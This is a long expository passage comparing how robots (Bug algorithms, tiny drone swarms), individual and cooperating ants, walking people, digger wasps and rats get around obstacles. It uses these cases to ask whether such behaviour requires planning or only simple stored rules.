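where *n*ᵢ is the number of times the line from start to target crosses the boundary of obstacle *i*. Only obstacles on that line count. Each time the robot hits an obstacle and leaves it, it uses up two crossings, and it never uses the same crossing again. It can therefore follow the same stretch of boundary at most *n*ᵢ/2 times, and it must finish because there are only so many crossings.

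If the target is 10 metres away and the line passes once through a single obstacle with a 12-metre perimeter, the line crosses the obstacle's boundary twice, so *n* = 2. The limits are 10 + 1.5 × 12 = 28 metres for Bug1 and 10 + ½ × 2 × 12 = 22 metres for Bug2. The actual paths are often shorter. The table compares them for a square obstacle with 3-metre sides, centred halfway along the line, with one side perpendicular to it.

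| Route | Upper limit | Actual length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug1 | 28 m | 25 m |
| Bug2 | 22 m | 13 m |
| Shortest path, for someone with a map | – | 10.6 m |

Bug2 does worse when an obstacle winds back and forth across the line. If the line crossed the boundary of the 12-metre obstacle ten times, Bug2's limit would rise to 70 metres, while Bug1's would stay at 28. Lumelsky and Stepanov compared Bug2 to people who try desperately to reach a target and get lost in the woods. They also proposed a compromise that starts as Bug2 and switches to Bug1 when the robot meets the line outside the stretch between its last leave point and the target. Under this rule, the robot passes any point on a boundary at most three times.

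McGuire and colleagues give the limit for Bug2 as *D* + Σ *p*ᵢ. This is correct if every obstacle is convex (has no hollows). It also holds for other shapes if a rubber band stretched around each obstacle would leave both the start and the target outside.

### What a planner could add

Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that no rule can guarantee a path shorter than about *D* + Σ *p*ᵢ for a robot that finds obstacles by touch. Suppose the robot starts at the closed end of a long corridor that opens away from the target, and reaches the target by whatever method it likes. If every stretch of wall it didn't touch were then erased, the robot would still take the same path, because it only learns about a wall by touching it. If it touched 5 metres of a thin wall on its way out, that wall has a perimeter of 10 metres, counting both sides. The robot also had to walk 5 metres out and 5 metres back,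 so its detour was as long as the wall's perimeter.

This limit also applies to a planner that has only touch and no map, because it has nothing to base its predictions on. Under those conditions, Bug2 already has the best possible guarantee for convex obstacles. A planner with a map would have gone round the square in 10.6 metres, but only because of the map.

Comparing routes becomes useful once the robot can see. In TangentBug, which McGuire and colleagues describe as probably the most cited work in the field, the robot uses a range sensor to find the left and right edges of an obstacle. For each edge, it adds the distance from itself to the edge and from the edge to the target, then heads for the edge with the smaller total. If the left edge is 3 metres from the robot and 8 from the target, and the right edge is 4 from the robot and 6 from the target, the totals are 11 and 10 metres,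 so the robot goes right. This counts here as a very small piece of planning. When the chosen route stops getting shorter, the robot falls back on a simpler method. It stores its closest distance to the target so far, follows the obstacle's boundary, and leaves when it senses a boundary point closer to the target than that.

### A stored mark of progress

Com and the potential field fail in the U because the robot responds only to where it is now. To get out, it has to move away from the target for a while, but from any point inside the U these rules send it back towards the closed end. Bug1 and Bug2 add a little memory of progress. A Bug2 robot stores its distance from the target when it hit the wall, and it won't leave the wall until it is closer than that. A Bug1 robot stores the point on the boundary nearest the target.

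McGuire and colleagues describe Com1, which repairs Com by storing just one number, the distance from the last point of contact to the target. In the U, the robot is further from the target when it reaches open ground than when it hit the closed end, so it keeps following the wall. It leaves the wall only once it has gone round to the far side.

Memory of progress alone wouldn't help the potential-field robot, because nothing would make it move again once it was at rest in the hollow. It also needs a rule like wall following that keeps it moving when the direct way is blocked. And the memory has to be about the target. In the Pledge algorithm, which is older than the Bug rules, a robot picks a direction, follows any wall it hits and keeps a running total of how far it has turned. It leaves the wall when the total returns to zero. This gets it out of a maze, but it can go straight past a target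 in the open because the algorithm doesn't use the target's position.

### From proof to robot

The guarantees depend on assumptions that real robots don't meet. The imaginary robot is a single point, so it fits through any gap. It moves on a flat surface, where there are only two ways round an obstacle, while a flying robot could also go over or under. Its obstacles don't touch each other, and it always knows exactly where it is, although Bug1 can work without the robot's coordinates if the robot can measure the direction and distance to the target. The memory requirement is easy to meet, since the robot only has to store a few numbers.

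A robot's main problem indoors is knowing its position, because satellite positioning is unreliable there. McGuire and colleagues tested several Bug rules in hundreds of simulated indoor environments and added various kinds of sensor error. Performance fell sharply, especially when the robot had to estimate its position from its own movements and the errors accumulated. A Bug2 robot whose estimate has drifted may leave the wall in the wrong place because it misjudges where the line is. Ants reduce the same kind of error by using landmarks, as *Egocentric information helps desert ants* notes. Likewise, the robots that tracked their progress with several sensors coped better when one sensor failed.

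A robot can track its progress without coordinates if there is a radio beacon at the target. In a rule called IBug, the robot turns towards the beacon and uses signal strength instead of distance. When it hits a wall, it stores the signal strength and compares later readings with it to decide when to leave the wall.

McGuire, De Wagter and colleagues (2019) used a related approach to explore unknown buildings in *Minimal navigation solution for a swarm of tiny flying robots*. According to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), they designed their rule for a 27-gram drone with four laser rangefinders that each measure distance in one direction. Each drone flies out in its own preferred direction and follows the walls it meets. It later returns by following a beacon at its starting point, as *tinySLAM-based exploration with a swarm of nano-UAVs* (2023) explains. The drones make no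 map. In TU Delft's *Swarm of tiny drones explores unknown environments*, Kimberly McGuire acknowledges that this makes their paths less efficient, but says that making a detailed map is too demanding for such small robots.

Duisterhof and colleagues designed a similar swarm, Sniffy Bug, to find gas leaks. *Exploring Unstructured Environments using Minimal Sensing on Cooperative Nano-Drones* (2024) explains that the drones use gas concentrations measured by the whole swarm to decide where to search, while each drone follows either a line or a wall. Such rules are still common on tiny drones because many lack the computing power to keep calculating the best path.

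### Single ants at a barrier

A desert ant's home vector gives it the direction and distance to its target, which are the inputs Bug1 needs. Schmidt, Collett and colleagues (1992), in *How desert ants cope with enforced detours on their way home*, tested whether *Cataglyphis fortis* keeps this vector up to date while going around an obstacle. They trained ants to forage 25 metres from the nest, caught them as they set off home, and released them in a test area either 2 or 12 metres from a wide barrier across their homeward path.

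The ants usually walked up to the barrier, turned aside when they got close and went round one end. They then headed in almost exactly the direction expected if they had updated the home vector throughout the detour.

For example, suppose the nest is 25 metres south of the release point and the barrier forces the ant 5 metres east. An ant released 12 metres from the barrier still has to go 13 metres south and 5 metres west when it passes the barrier's end, so it should head about 21° west of south. An ant released 2 metres from the barrier still has 23 metres to go south, so it should head about 12° west of south. An ant that returned to its original compass bearing would walk due south in both cases and miss the nest by 5 metres.

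Heading straight for the nest from the end of the barrier looks more like Com than Bug2, which would have taken the ant back along the far side to its original line. But the experiment can't show whether the ants also store a mark of progress, because Com gets past a straight barrier too. A U-shaped barrier would be a better test. (Groups of ants carrying a load have faced more complex barriers than this one.)

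Islam, Deeti and colleagues (2021), in *Detour learning ability and the effect of novel sensory cues on learning*, tested whether the tree-climbing bull ant *Myrmecia midas* could get past a barrier. They put cardboard halfway round the tree trunk, 1 metre up, on the side the ants normally climbed. On their first trip, 46% of the 104 ants failed to get past it. By the fifth trip, almost all succeeded.

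On an ant's first successful trip past the barrier, its path below the barrier didn't differ significantly from its usual route, so it probably turned aside only when it was close. On later trips it moved sideways much sooner, starting between 10 and 20 centimetres above the ground, which shortened the trip. On the larger tree, the barrier extended about 50 centimetres to each side, so an ant that climbed straight up and then followed it covered about 150 centimetres, while a diagonal path from the base to the barrier's edge was 112.

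The ants seem to have first found a way round the barrier by reacting to it locally, and then learned that path as a route. They mostly kept to it after the experimenters moved the barrier higher, cut a gap in the middle or took it away, much as other ants kept going round a trap that the experimenters had covered. But screens that hid the surroundings disrupted the ants badly, and so did a strip of cloth or a line of perfume, even though the ants normally rely on vision rather than smell or touch.

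### How people walk past obstacles

People usually see an obstacle before they reach it and curve smoothly around it. In *A Dynamical Model of Visually-Guided Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection*, Fajen, Warren and colleagues (2003) asked whether such paths require a plan. They had volunteers walk around a 12-metre-square room while wearing headsets that showed virtual goals and obstacles.

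In the first experiment, a goal appeared 5° to 25° to one side after the walker had taken a few steps. People turned towards it faster when it was further to the side and when it was closer. In the second, an obstacle appeared near the direct path to a goal. People turned away faster when the obstacle was closer and when it was more directly ahead.

The team turned these findings into an equation for how quickly a walker's rate of turning changes:

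turning acceleration = −*b* *r* − *k* *a* (e^(−*c*₁*d*) + *c*₂) + Σ *m* *a*ᵢ e^(−*c*₃|*a*ᵢ|) e^(−*c*₄*d*ᵢ)

The first term is damping. Here *r* is the current rate of turning, and the term resists it, which keeps the path smooth.

The second term turns the walker towards the goal. The angle *a* is the walker's heading minus the direction of the goal, and *d* is the distance to the goal. The turn is proportional to the angle and weakens with distance, but *c*₂ stops it from fading to zero, so even a distant goal affects the walker's heading.

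The third term turns the walker away from each obstacle *i*, at angle *a*ᵢ and distance *d*ᵢ. It is strongest for an obstacle about 8° or 9° off the walker's heading. Obstacles more than 30° to the side or more than 4 metres away have almost no effect, so the walker needs no memory of the whole scene.

The remaining letters are constants. With angles in radians, distances in metres and time in seconds, the best fit was *b* = 3.25, *k* = 7.5, *c*₁ = 0.4, *c*₂ = 0.4, *m* = 198, *c*₃ = 6.5 and *c*₄ = 0.8. With these values, the model accounted for about 98% of the variation in the average human data from both experiments.

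Suppose the goal is 5 metres away and 10° to the right, and an obstacle is 5° to the right. If the walker isn't turning yet, the goal contributes a rightward acceleration of 0.70. An obstacle 4 metres away contributes a leftward acceleration of 0.40, so the walker starts to turn right. An obstacle 2 metres away contributes a leftward acceleration of 1.98, so the walker starts to turn left. The walker ends up on one side of the obstacle or the other without the equation comparing the two paths.

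A third experiment tested which side of an obstacle people chose when it stood between their heading and the goal. The model predicted that they would pass on the goal's side more often if the goal was nearer or if the angle between the obstacle and the goal was larger. They did, but they switched to that side at an angle of 2° to 4°, while the model switched at 7° to 10°. The team could match the human paths by doubling *c*₄ to 1.6, which makes the simulated walker pass obstacles more closely. They made this adjustment after seeing the results, so the experiment supports the predicted trends better than it supports the original parameter values.

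In simulations with two obstacles, the model's route could look deliberately chosen. As the team moved the more distant obstacle outwards, the route changed from passing left of both obstacles to passing right of both, and then to passing between them. The simulated walker also reached the goal without a collision in every simulation with ten randomly placed obstacles. In a scene with five obstacles, its path was 6.70 metres long, compared with 7.55 metres for a potential-field method.

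Fajen and colleagues point out that the walker in their model can't come to rest where forces cancel, as it could in a potential field, because the model controls only turning and keeps speed constant. The walker may pass between the obstacles, or go around them, overshoot the goal and turn back. But equal obstacles on both sides can still cancel each other's effect on turning, and the walker may then enter a gap that is too narrow or hit an obstacle in the middle of a symmetrical group. Random variation in the turns might help in simple cases.

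Keeping the walker's speed constant causes other problems. In one simulation, the walker passed to the left of an obstacle at 0.25 metres per second and to the right at 1 metre per second. Real people's choice of side may also depend on their speed, but the team hadn't tested this, and people presumably slow down when they are about to hit something. The model also treats obstacles as points, so it cannot represent a wall. Warren (2013) describes a later version that also covers intercepting a moving target and following another person.

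The good fit shows that a walker could produce these paths without planning, though people may still plan them. Fajen and colleagues expected that mazes would need more sophisticated strategies and more knowledge of the whole layout. Lumelsky and Stepanov's robot gets through a maze without that knowledge, but it needs its stored mark of progress, and the steering equation has no equivalent. A person who walks into a U-shaped dead end has to turn round and walk away from the goal. Under the equation, the goal's effect on turning is strongest when the goal is directly behind the walker, so the walker would keep turning back towards the closed end. People who walk out of dead ends must be using something the equation leaves out, which could be anything from one remembered distance to a complete plan.

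## How groups of ants bring a large load home

The desert ants and bull ants that got round a barrier were travelling alone, but ants also work together to bring home food that is too heavy for one of them. Biologists call this cooperative transport, when two or more individuals move an item at the same time. The load can get stuck at a gap that every ant can walk through. According to *Heuristic rules for cooperative transport in wood ant nest maintenance*, biologists have recorded cooperative transport in at least 40 genera of ants. Much of the experimental work is on the longhorn crazy ant, *Paratrechina longicornis*, which is about 3 millimetres long and carries home insects much larger than itself.

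### Pullers, lifters and newcomers

In *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* (2015), Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues put rings of food several metres from a nest and filmed the ants carrying them. The load's speed rose in proportion to the number of carriers, at least up to 15. If each ant had pulled in its own direction, many of the pulls would have cancelled, and four times as many ants would have moved the load only about twice as fast. The carriers were clearly aligning their efforts, but not by following one leader. Some ants held on for the whole trip, and the load followed their direction no more closely than it followed the other ants'.

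The team's explanation is that carriers respond to the forces they feel through the load. Ants at the front mostly pull, while ants at the back mostly lift, which reduces friction with the ground. If the load reverses, the ants swap roles. Ron, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-stability in cooperative transport by ants in the presence of obstacles*, write the average rates of switching as

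lifting to pulling: *k* e^(*f*/*F*)

pulling to lifting: *k* e^(−*f*/*F*)

Here *k* is a basic rate, and *f* is the part of the total pull along the ant's own pulling direction, positive for an ant at the front and negative for one at the back. *F* is the ant's "individuality", which sets how strong the pull has to be before the ant goes along with it. If the pull is as strong as *F*, an ant at the front spends 88% of its time pulling and an ant at the back only 12%. If *F* is ten times larger, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the ants nearly ignore one another.

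This rule keeps the load moving but doesn't direct it toward the nest, so the group depends on newcomers for direction. An ant walking freely near the load knows the way home, and when it takes hold, it pulls in that direction whatever the others are doing. After several seconds it loses its bearings, perhaps because the load blocks its antennae, and it then behaves like the other carriers. Gelblum and colleagues estimated that between 0.35 and 1.4 ants were steering at any moment. When they moved a load, with its carriers still attached, to a clean board about 75 centimetres away, where there were no informed ants, the carriers kept it moving, but it wandered instead of heading for the nest.

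The carriers therefore keep the load's heading steady, and the newcomers supply the goal. If something knocks the load off course, the next newcomers pull it back towards the nest and the others join in. (Physicists who study these ants use "persistence" for the steady heading alone, which is narrower than the sense used here.)

Carriers must conform enough to add their strength to a newcomer's pull, but not so strongly that they won't yield to it. In the team's simulations, a newcomer moved the load furthest towards the nest when individuality was intermediate, and the value that best fitted the real ants was close to this optimum. The model also predicted that larger loads would take straighter paths, because each ant feels the combined pull of more carriers. Real ants did move larger rings along straighter paths, up to a radius of 8 centimetres.

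*Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* used a robot in place of the newcomer. The robot applied small forces to a load that the ants could move only around a fixed hinge, and it needed the strength of two or three ants to make the group reverse. A newcomer in the open has an easier task because it can turn the load through a series of smaller angles.

### A gap too small for the load

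Many ants accompany the load without carrying it and help guide it with scent. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* (Fonio, Heyman and colleagues, 2016) reports 1.4 scent marks per second around a moving load. An ant usually began a string of marks close to the load and stopped within about 10 centimetres, although the nest was several metres away. The scent evaporates fast and attracts ants for only about a minute. On average, each new mark turned the load slightly towards it.

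On open ground the marks point accurately to the nest. At a wall with a narrow gap, they lead through the gap, because the ants mark a route that suits an ant rather than the load. In an experiment with such a wall, the ants moved the load away from the gap and the marks, sideways along the wall and eventually round the end. A potential-field robot could have got stuck at the gap in a local minimum.

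Ron and colleagues studied how a load carried by ants gets away from a gap it cannot fit through. They enclosed the load in a frame measuring 80 by 60 centimetres, with a single 0.5-centimetre gap on the side facing the nest that only the ants could pass through. The load was a ring with a radius of 0.5, 1 or 2 centimetres, and the team ran five experiments of about an hour with each size.

The largest rings swung back and forth along the wall fairly regularly. When such a ring passes the gap, the newcomers' pull starts to oppose its motion instead of helping it, so the ring slows down. But the other carriers are already pulling together, and they take it well past the gap before they reverse. The smallest rings sometimes swung like this and sometimes stayed near the gap. With only a few carriers, a chance change in who is pulling can stop them from pulling together just as the load reaches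 the gap, or get them pulling together again so that the load moves away.

Staying near the gap might let the ants squeeze soft food through, while a long swing might take the load to the end of the wall. The frame had no such way out, so the experiment tested the two kinds of motion but not how often they solve the problem. The model reproduced the length of stays at the gap better than the length of periods of swinging. Stays averaged 6.8 seconds in the simulation and 5.1 seconds in the experiments, but periods of swinging averaged about 56,000 seconds in the simulation and 250 in the experiments.

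Unlike Lumelsky and Stepanov's robots, the ants carrying the load store no record of their progress. The load can move away from the goal for a while because the ants agree on a direction, and this agreement lasts only as long as enough of them keep pulling the same way.

### Labyrinths of cubes

Natural ground has many obstacles, and they can join up into dead ends. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* (2020), Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues scattered small cubes at random over a board measuring 70 by 50 centimetres. The ants had to carry a ring with a radius of 1 centimetre to the side of the board nearest the nest. They could fit through gaps that were too narrow for the ring. With no cubes, the crossing took less than a minute and a half on average, and the team allowed eight minutes for each maze. The team counted a trial as a failure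 if the ants carried the ring over the cubes.

The team measured difficulty by coverage, the share of the board that the centre of the ring couldn't reach. The ants solved some mazes with coverage up to 55%, or about 300 cubes. Their limit was close to the point where most mazes became impossible, because at around 60% the cubes usually formed barriers with no way through.

To see how much of this was luck, the team compared the ants with simulated rings that drifted towards the nest with random jitter. The simplest simulation was a biased random walk on a grid, which can stall at any obstacle. A better version, the "pinball model", treated the ring as a disc falling slowly through an array of pegs, so it could roll past single cubes as the ants' ring did. The researchers set its speed and jitter to match the ants on an empty board and ran it 200 times in each maze.

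The pinball model did about as well as the ants when there were few cubes, but the ants did clearly better when the cubes formed larger traps. The simulated ring could escape a trap only when its jitter happened to carry it far enough backwards. The team tried increasing the jitter when the ring was stuck, and tried sending it off in a new random direction, but the model still did worse than the ants. Detecting that the load is stuck therefore does not fully explain the ants' success.

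The simulated rings lacked information from beyond the load. When the team filmed loads stuck in a wedge-shaped trap, about 99% of the ant traffic around the load was within 10 centimetres of it. Ants returning from this area could take hold and pull towards a route that the carriers hadn't sensed. When the researchers kept ants from entering the trap by other routes, the load covered much less of the trap.

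The team then gave the pinball model a sensing range. When the simulated ring hit an obstacle, it headed temporarily for a point on the obstacle's edge from which it could get past. With a range of 10 centimetres, the model almost matched the ants. A shorter range made it worse. A longer one didn't help, because 93.6% of the traps in the mazes the ants could solve were smaller than 10 centimetres.

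The researchers also proved that the range needs to grow only with the logarithm of the maze's size in a large random maze, as long as the maze isn't too close to being blocked. This is because the chance of meeting an obstacle falls exponentially with the obstacle's size. In simulations of a very large maze, a walker with such a range was more than 200 times faster than the biased random walk. The ants forage over about 10 metres, or 1,000 cube widths. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, which the team called the same order of magnitude as the ants' range of 10 centimetres, or 10 cube widths. The match is only rough, since the logarithm in the proof can be multiplied by a constant, and the team didn't claim that evolution had tuned the ants to these mazes.

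In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, Feinerman, who led this research, says that the carriers' combined motion rolls the load over rocks, and individual ants that know the surroundings free it from dead ends.

### Clearing the way

The ants can also remove small obstacles before the load reaches them. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, first saw this in the field, where some ants picked up bits of gravel while others hauled a dead mantis. In their experiments, they used 1.5-millimetre beads instead of gravel. They usually pinned the food in place so it wouldn't smear the beads, since an ant might carry off a bead just because it tasted of food.

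The researchers mapped 292 bead removals over 25 experiments. The ants mostly took beads about 4 centimetres from the food, on the side towards the nest. They carried the beads about 5 centimetres and dropped them away from the main path, which left a clearer strip between the food and the nest. If the ants had mistaken the beads for food, they would have carried them all the way home.

To test whether clearing matters, the team placed a corridor on the ants' route. It was 3 centimetres long and 1 centimetre wide, and either empty or filled with 70 to 75 beads. The table gives the median time the food took to pass through.

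| Food | Empty corridor | Corridor full of beads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large load | 12.8 s | 182.3 s |
| Crumbs carried by single ants | 1 s | 2 s |

The large load couldn't pass until the ants had removed most of the beads, so they spent most of the 182.3 seconds clearing them. The load then went through in about ten seconds. In a wider passage, the team pinned the beads down so the ants couldn't remove them. These beads held up the large load but made no significant difference to ants carrying crumbs, so an ant that clears a bead is removing something that hardly hinders the ant itself.

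The ants also cleared beads mainly when it was useful. In four trials with a large piece of food, they cleared 259 beads. In six trials with a pile of crumbs of the same food, they cleared 12, and moved most of those only a few millimetres.

Clearing beads from the load's path looks like foresight, but ants may do it without recognising that a big load is coming, working out its path and predicting which beads will be in the way. When the team followed the first 178 ants to arrive in one experiment, 18 cleared beads, and only eight of those had touched the food. The other ten had no direct experience of the load.

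The team therefore looked for a simpler trigger. Ants that cleared a bead had met about as many other ants in the previous ten seconds as ants that left one alone, which counted against crowding as the trigger. To test whether scent was the trigger, one researcher picked 155 encounters between an ant and a bead, and another checked each for fresh scent marks without knowing what the ant did next. The ants removed the bead in 72 of these encounters, and in 97.2% of those, another ant had laid a mark within 2 centimetres of the bead during the previous two seconds. Such marks were far less common in encounters where the ant left the bead in place.

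Scent also explains why the ants cleared so little around crumbs. Of the ants returning from the large food, 77% laid a series of marks, compared with 24% of those returning from crumbs. The marks drew in more ants, which laid more marks in turn. The number of ants peaked at a median of 130 around the large food and seven around the crumbs. An ant near the large food was therefore much more likely than one near crumbs to meet a bead and a fresh mark together.

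Once an ant had removed one bead, it could keep clearing without a fresh mark. Of the 167 clearers the team tracked, 42 removed more than one bead, and together they accounted for 289 of the 414 beads. One removed 64 in a row. Fresh marks were much less closely tied to these later removals, so the first mark seems to switch the ant into a clearing state that can outlast the mark. Repeat clearers tended to work in one sector around the food, though one took 17 beads from one side and then moved to another. Memory may play some part in this.

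### Foresight without a purpose in mind

Fresh marks are a good guide to where the load will go, because ants lay them near the load and towards the nest, and newcomers pull the load towards the marks. A rule such as "if you meet a bead beside a fresh mark, carry it away" will therefore tend to clear the load's path before it arrives, even though each ant responds only to what it has just met. This rule is a heuristic in the sense used here, and the small amount of information it stores is the clearing state.

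If this is right, the ants should also clear beads when there are marks but no load. Fonio and colleagues offered them oil from canned tuna, and almost 90% of the ants that arrived in the first ten minutes laid marks. Some ants then cleared nearby beads, although there was nothing to carry. The rule normally helps ants transport large food because they lay many marks when they find it.

The researchers take these results as strong evidence that individual ants don't represent the purpose of clearing. The misfire doesn't quite establish this, because an ant that understood the purpose, and took the marks as a sign that a load was on its way, would have made the same mistake. A stricter test would follow ants that had already visited the oil and found nothing to carry. If they cleared beads as readily as ants that hadn't been there, it would be hard to argue that they were preparing for a load.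 Another test would scatter beads in front of a gap too narrow for the load. If the ants follow the simple rule, they will clear the beads anyway, because they lay marks there too.

### The same puzzle for ants and people

A group can be better than its members at one task and worse at another, so it helps to compare them on the same problem. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) does this with a version of the "piano movers" puzzle, which the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* describes as a classic problem in robot motion planning. The solver has to get a T-shaped object through two narrow doorways, one after the other. The T gets through only after a particular sequence of turns. Pushing its long end into the first doorway, the obvious first move, doesn't work.

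The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions. The ants' T smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second doorway. The people's T had wheels and handles. People worked alone or in groups of up to 26, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. Some groups could talk freely. In others, people wore masks and glasses and could not speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling on the handles, much as ants do.

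Giancotti, in *My Notes on*, quotes the paper at length and gives approximate success rates. The rates for ants count solutions after any number of attempts, while those for people count only solutions in fewer than 13 attempts, so the two aren't directly comparable.

| Solver | Success |
| --- | --- |
| One ant | Very few solved it |
| About 7 ants | About half |
| About 80 ants | All |
| One person | About 60% |
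| Silent group of people | About 17% |
| Talking group of people | About 75% |

People did better than ants on average, but the best ant groups beat the worst human ones. Ants improved greatly as their groups grew, while groups of people who couldn't talk did much worse than people working alone.

Large groups of ants did better because their load moved more steadily. With few carriers, the T kept changing direction and often went back into a dead end. With about 80, it hit a wall and slid along it until it reached an opening. Dreyer and colleagues call this an emergent short-term memory, because the group keeps its direction even if no ant remembers it. They compare the result to the rule of keeping your right hand on the wall of a maze. The ants' load occasionally leaves the wall and hits it somewhere else, which helps them avoid circling forever, as a strict wall follower can.

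The team reproduced the ants' performance with simulated ants that had no information about the puzzle. Each newcomer pulled towards the nest for about ten seconds and then tended to pull whichever way its part of the load was moving. This tendency was stronger in larger groups. The real ants' success therefore probably did not depend on any of them understanding the shape of the T.

Silent people also aligned their pulls once the load began to move, and the majority of those who pulled first effectively decided the direction. Unlike ants, they seem to have pulled the way they expected others to choose. The team suggests that people gave up better ideas in favour of the obvious move, which was usually wrong in this puzzle. The participants may also have had a poor view of the whole puzzle from their places around the T, so the drop to 17% wasn't necessarily due to silence alone.

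Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing a move before they made it. Talking restored their performance, but only to about the level of an average person working alone, or slightly above. They didn't do better than their best member, apparently because talking didn't help them identify that person.

### Is the group searching?

A group of ants pushes a T-shaped load into one position after another and finds out that a position doesn't work by carrying the load there, much as a lone ant checks for its nest by walking. A planner also produces possibilities and discards those that fail, but it tries them out in its imagination, so the ants aren't doing central search. The ants also keep only a recent direction, not a list of failed positions, so they can make the same mistake twice.

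The labyrinths are a harder case because ants explore up to 10 centimetres around a stuck load and find several ways out before the load has moved along any of them. This is close to generating alternatives in advance, and the extended pinball model even includes selecting a point to head for. But the ants discover only that an ant can get through a route. The newcomers then pull, and the load moves in the direction of the combined pull until it either fits between the cubes or gets stuck. This is arbitration, because the routes compete through the strength of the pull at that moment.

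A group of ants could plan even if no single ant predicts anything, just as people plan although no single neuron does. To plan, the group would need something that represents a position the load hasn't reached, and would have to use it to reject bad options. The scent marks meet the first condition. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman describe them as external representations of the load's possible routes, and ants act on them by clearing beads before the load arrives. The researchers didn't test whether a colony can work with these representations separately from moving the load, and at the narrow gap the marks led towards a route the load couldn't take.

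An experimenter could test the second condition by giving a group two marked exits at equal distances, one wide enough for the load and one just too narrow. Ants that only try positions should take the load to the narrow exit first about half the time, while a group that planned would go to the wide one first.

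## Experiments that tell planning from learned responses

An animal that keeps repeating a mistake seems unable to plan. For decades, the best-known example was a story about a wasp, but most people who told it left out half of the results.

### The wasp that kept checking its burrow

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her young. She drags a cricket to the entrance, goes inside alone for a moment, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In 1879, the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times and that she never took it straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish"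 for behaviour that seems intelligent but is purely mechanical.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) re-examined the original reports. Fabre had found another colony where the wasps learned after a few repeats to drag the cricket straight in. Later experimenters also got mixed results.

| Experimenter | Wasp | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabre (1879) | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times, but most in another colony soon stopped |
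| George and Elizabeth Peckham (1900) | *Sphex ichneumonea* | A single wasp stopped after 4, 4 and 7 repeats on different days |
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Wasps stopped after up to 20 repeats |
| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Wasps stopped after three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann (1985) | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times and 10 stopped sooner |

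Five of Brockmann's other wasps gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

The visit may also serve a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow, so they can't skip it without learning to turn somewhere else. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey stops it from getting stuck in the tunnel.

Neither repeating the visit nor stopping shows whether a wasp plans. A wasp that repeats the visit may be following a rule that usually works. She may stop through arbitration rather than planning, because the response weakens each time she uses it until another, such as grabbing the cricket, becomes stronger.

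One of Teschner's wasps nested on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away from the entrance six times. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and held it with her legs while she turned round. This could be insight, but she could also have varied her movements over the six failures until something worked.

Rigidity in one task is also weak evidence of an animal's other abilities. The wasps that repeated the visit up to 20 times in Baerends's experiment each looked after several nests. What a wasp found when she inspected a nest determined how many caterpillars she brought to it that day and even the next. Baerends confirmed this by changing the contents of artificial plaster nests.

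### A trail that ants can't learn to avoid

A better test gives an animal information that should change its behaviour and measures whether it does. Wenig, Bach and Czaczkes (2021, *Hard limits to cognitive flexibility*) ran such a test on the black garden ant *Lasius niger*, which follows scent trails innately.

The team built a Y-shaped maze. A scent trail marked the arm that led to bitter quinine, and the unmarked arm led to sugar solution. They kept changing which side had the trail, so an ant could find the sugar reliably only by avoiding the scent. They tested 31 ants on up to 25 visits each.

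At first, the ants chose the sugar arm about 6.5% of the time. This rose to 50% after about ten visits, but rose no further. Most ants had started to favour either the left or the right arm, regardless of its smell, and turned back if they found quinine. This rule got them to the sugar faster than following the trail.

The team then tried to rule out other explanations. The ants had learned to check the drop with their antennae before drinking, so a wrong choice did them very little harm. The team added an electric shock that the ants couldn't avoid, but another 31 ants also stayed at about 50%. The team also removed the choice of sides by putting 29 ants on a straight runway that had a trail only when it led to quinine. The ants gradually slowed on these runs but still ran faster to the quinine than to the sugar.

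By contrast, the ants easily learned to avoid a lemon scent. Twelve ants that had initially chosen a lemon-scented arm each got one rewarded run without lemon and one punished run with it. They then chose the unscented arm on all 144 visits.

If an ant chose by comparing the shock it expected at the end of one arm with the sugar at the end of the other, it should have done as well with the trail as with lemon. The results look more like separate responses whose strengths the ant can adjust within limits. Experience could eliminate the ant's attraction to the trail, but it couldn't make the ant avoid the trail.

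One result from the shock experiment doesn't fit this neatly. The ants twice explored the maze for a minute without sugar, quinine or shocks. They spent 47% of that minute on the unmarked arm after 20 visits, and 78% after 25. They may have been learning something that their ordinary choices didn't show.

### Making a reward worthless

Wenig's ants learned about each arm by walking down it. A planner should be able to change its behaviour earlier, as soon as it finds out that the result is no longer worth having. Psychologists test for this with outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used with rats in 1981. The experiment had three stages:

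1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that they didn't have to work for.
2. The experimenters made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, so that they no longer wanted it. The lever played no part in this stage.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced any food.

If pressing is a pure habit, meaning a response to the lever that food has strengthened, then the habit's strength changes only when the rat presses and something follows. The rat has never pressed the lever and then become ill, so the habit should be as strong as before. The final stage has to be without food because otherwise a rat could press, get a disgusting pellet and learn from that to stop.

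Now suppose that the rat predicts what pressing will bring. Its urge to press might then be

*p* × *v*

where *p* is the chance that a press produces a pellet and *v* is how much the rat wants one. If *p* is 0.1 and *v* is 10, the urge is 1. The illness reduces *v* to zero, so the urge also falls to zero, although the rat has learned nothing new about the lever.

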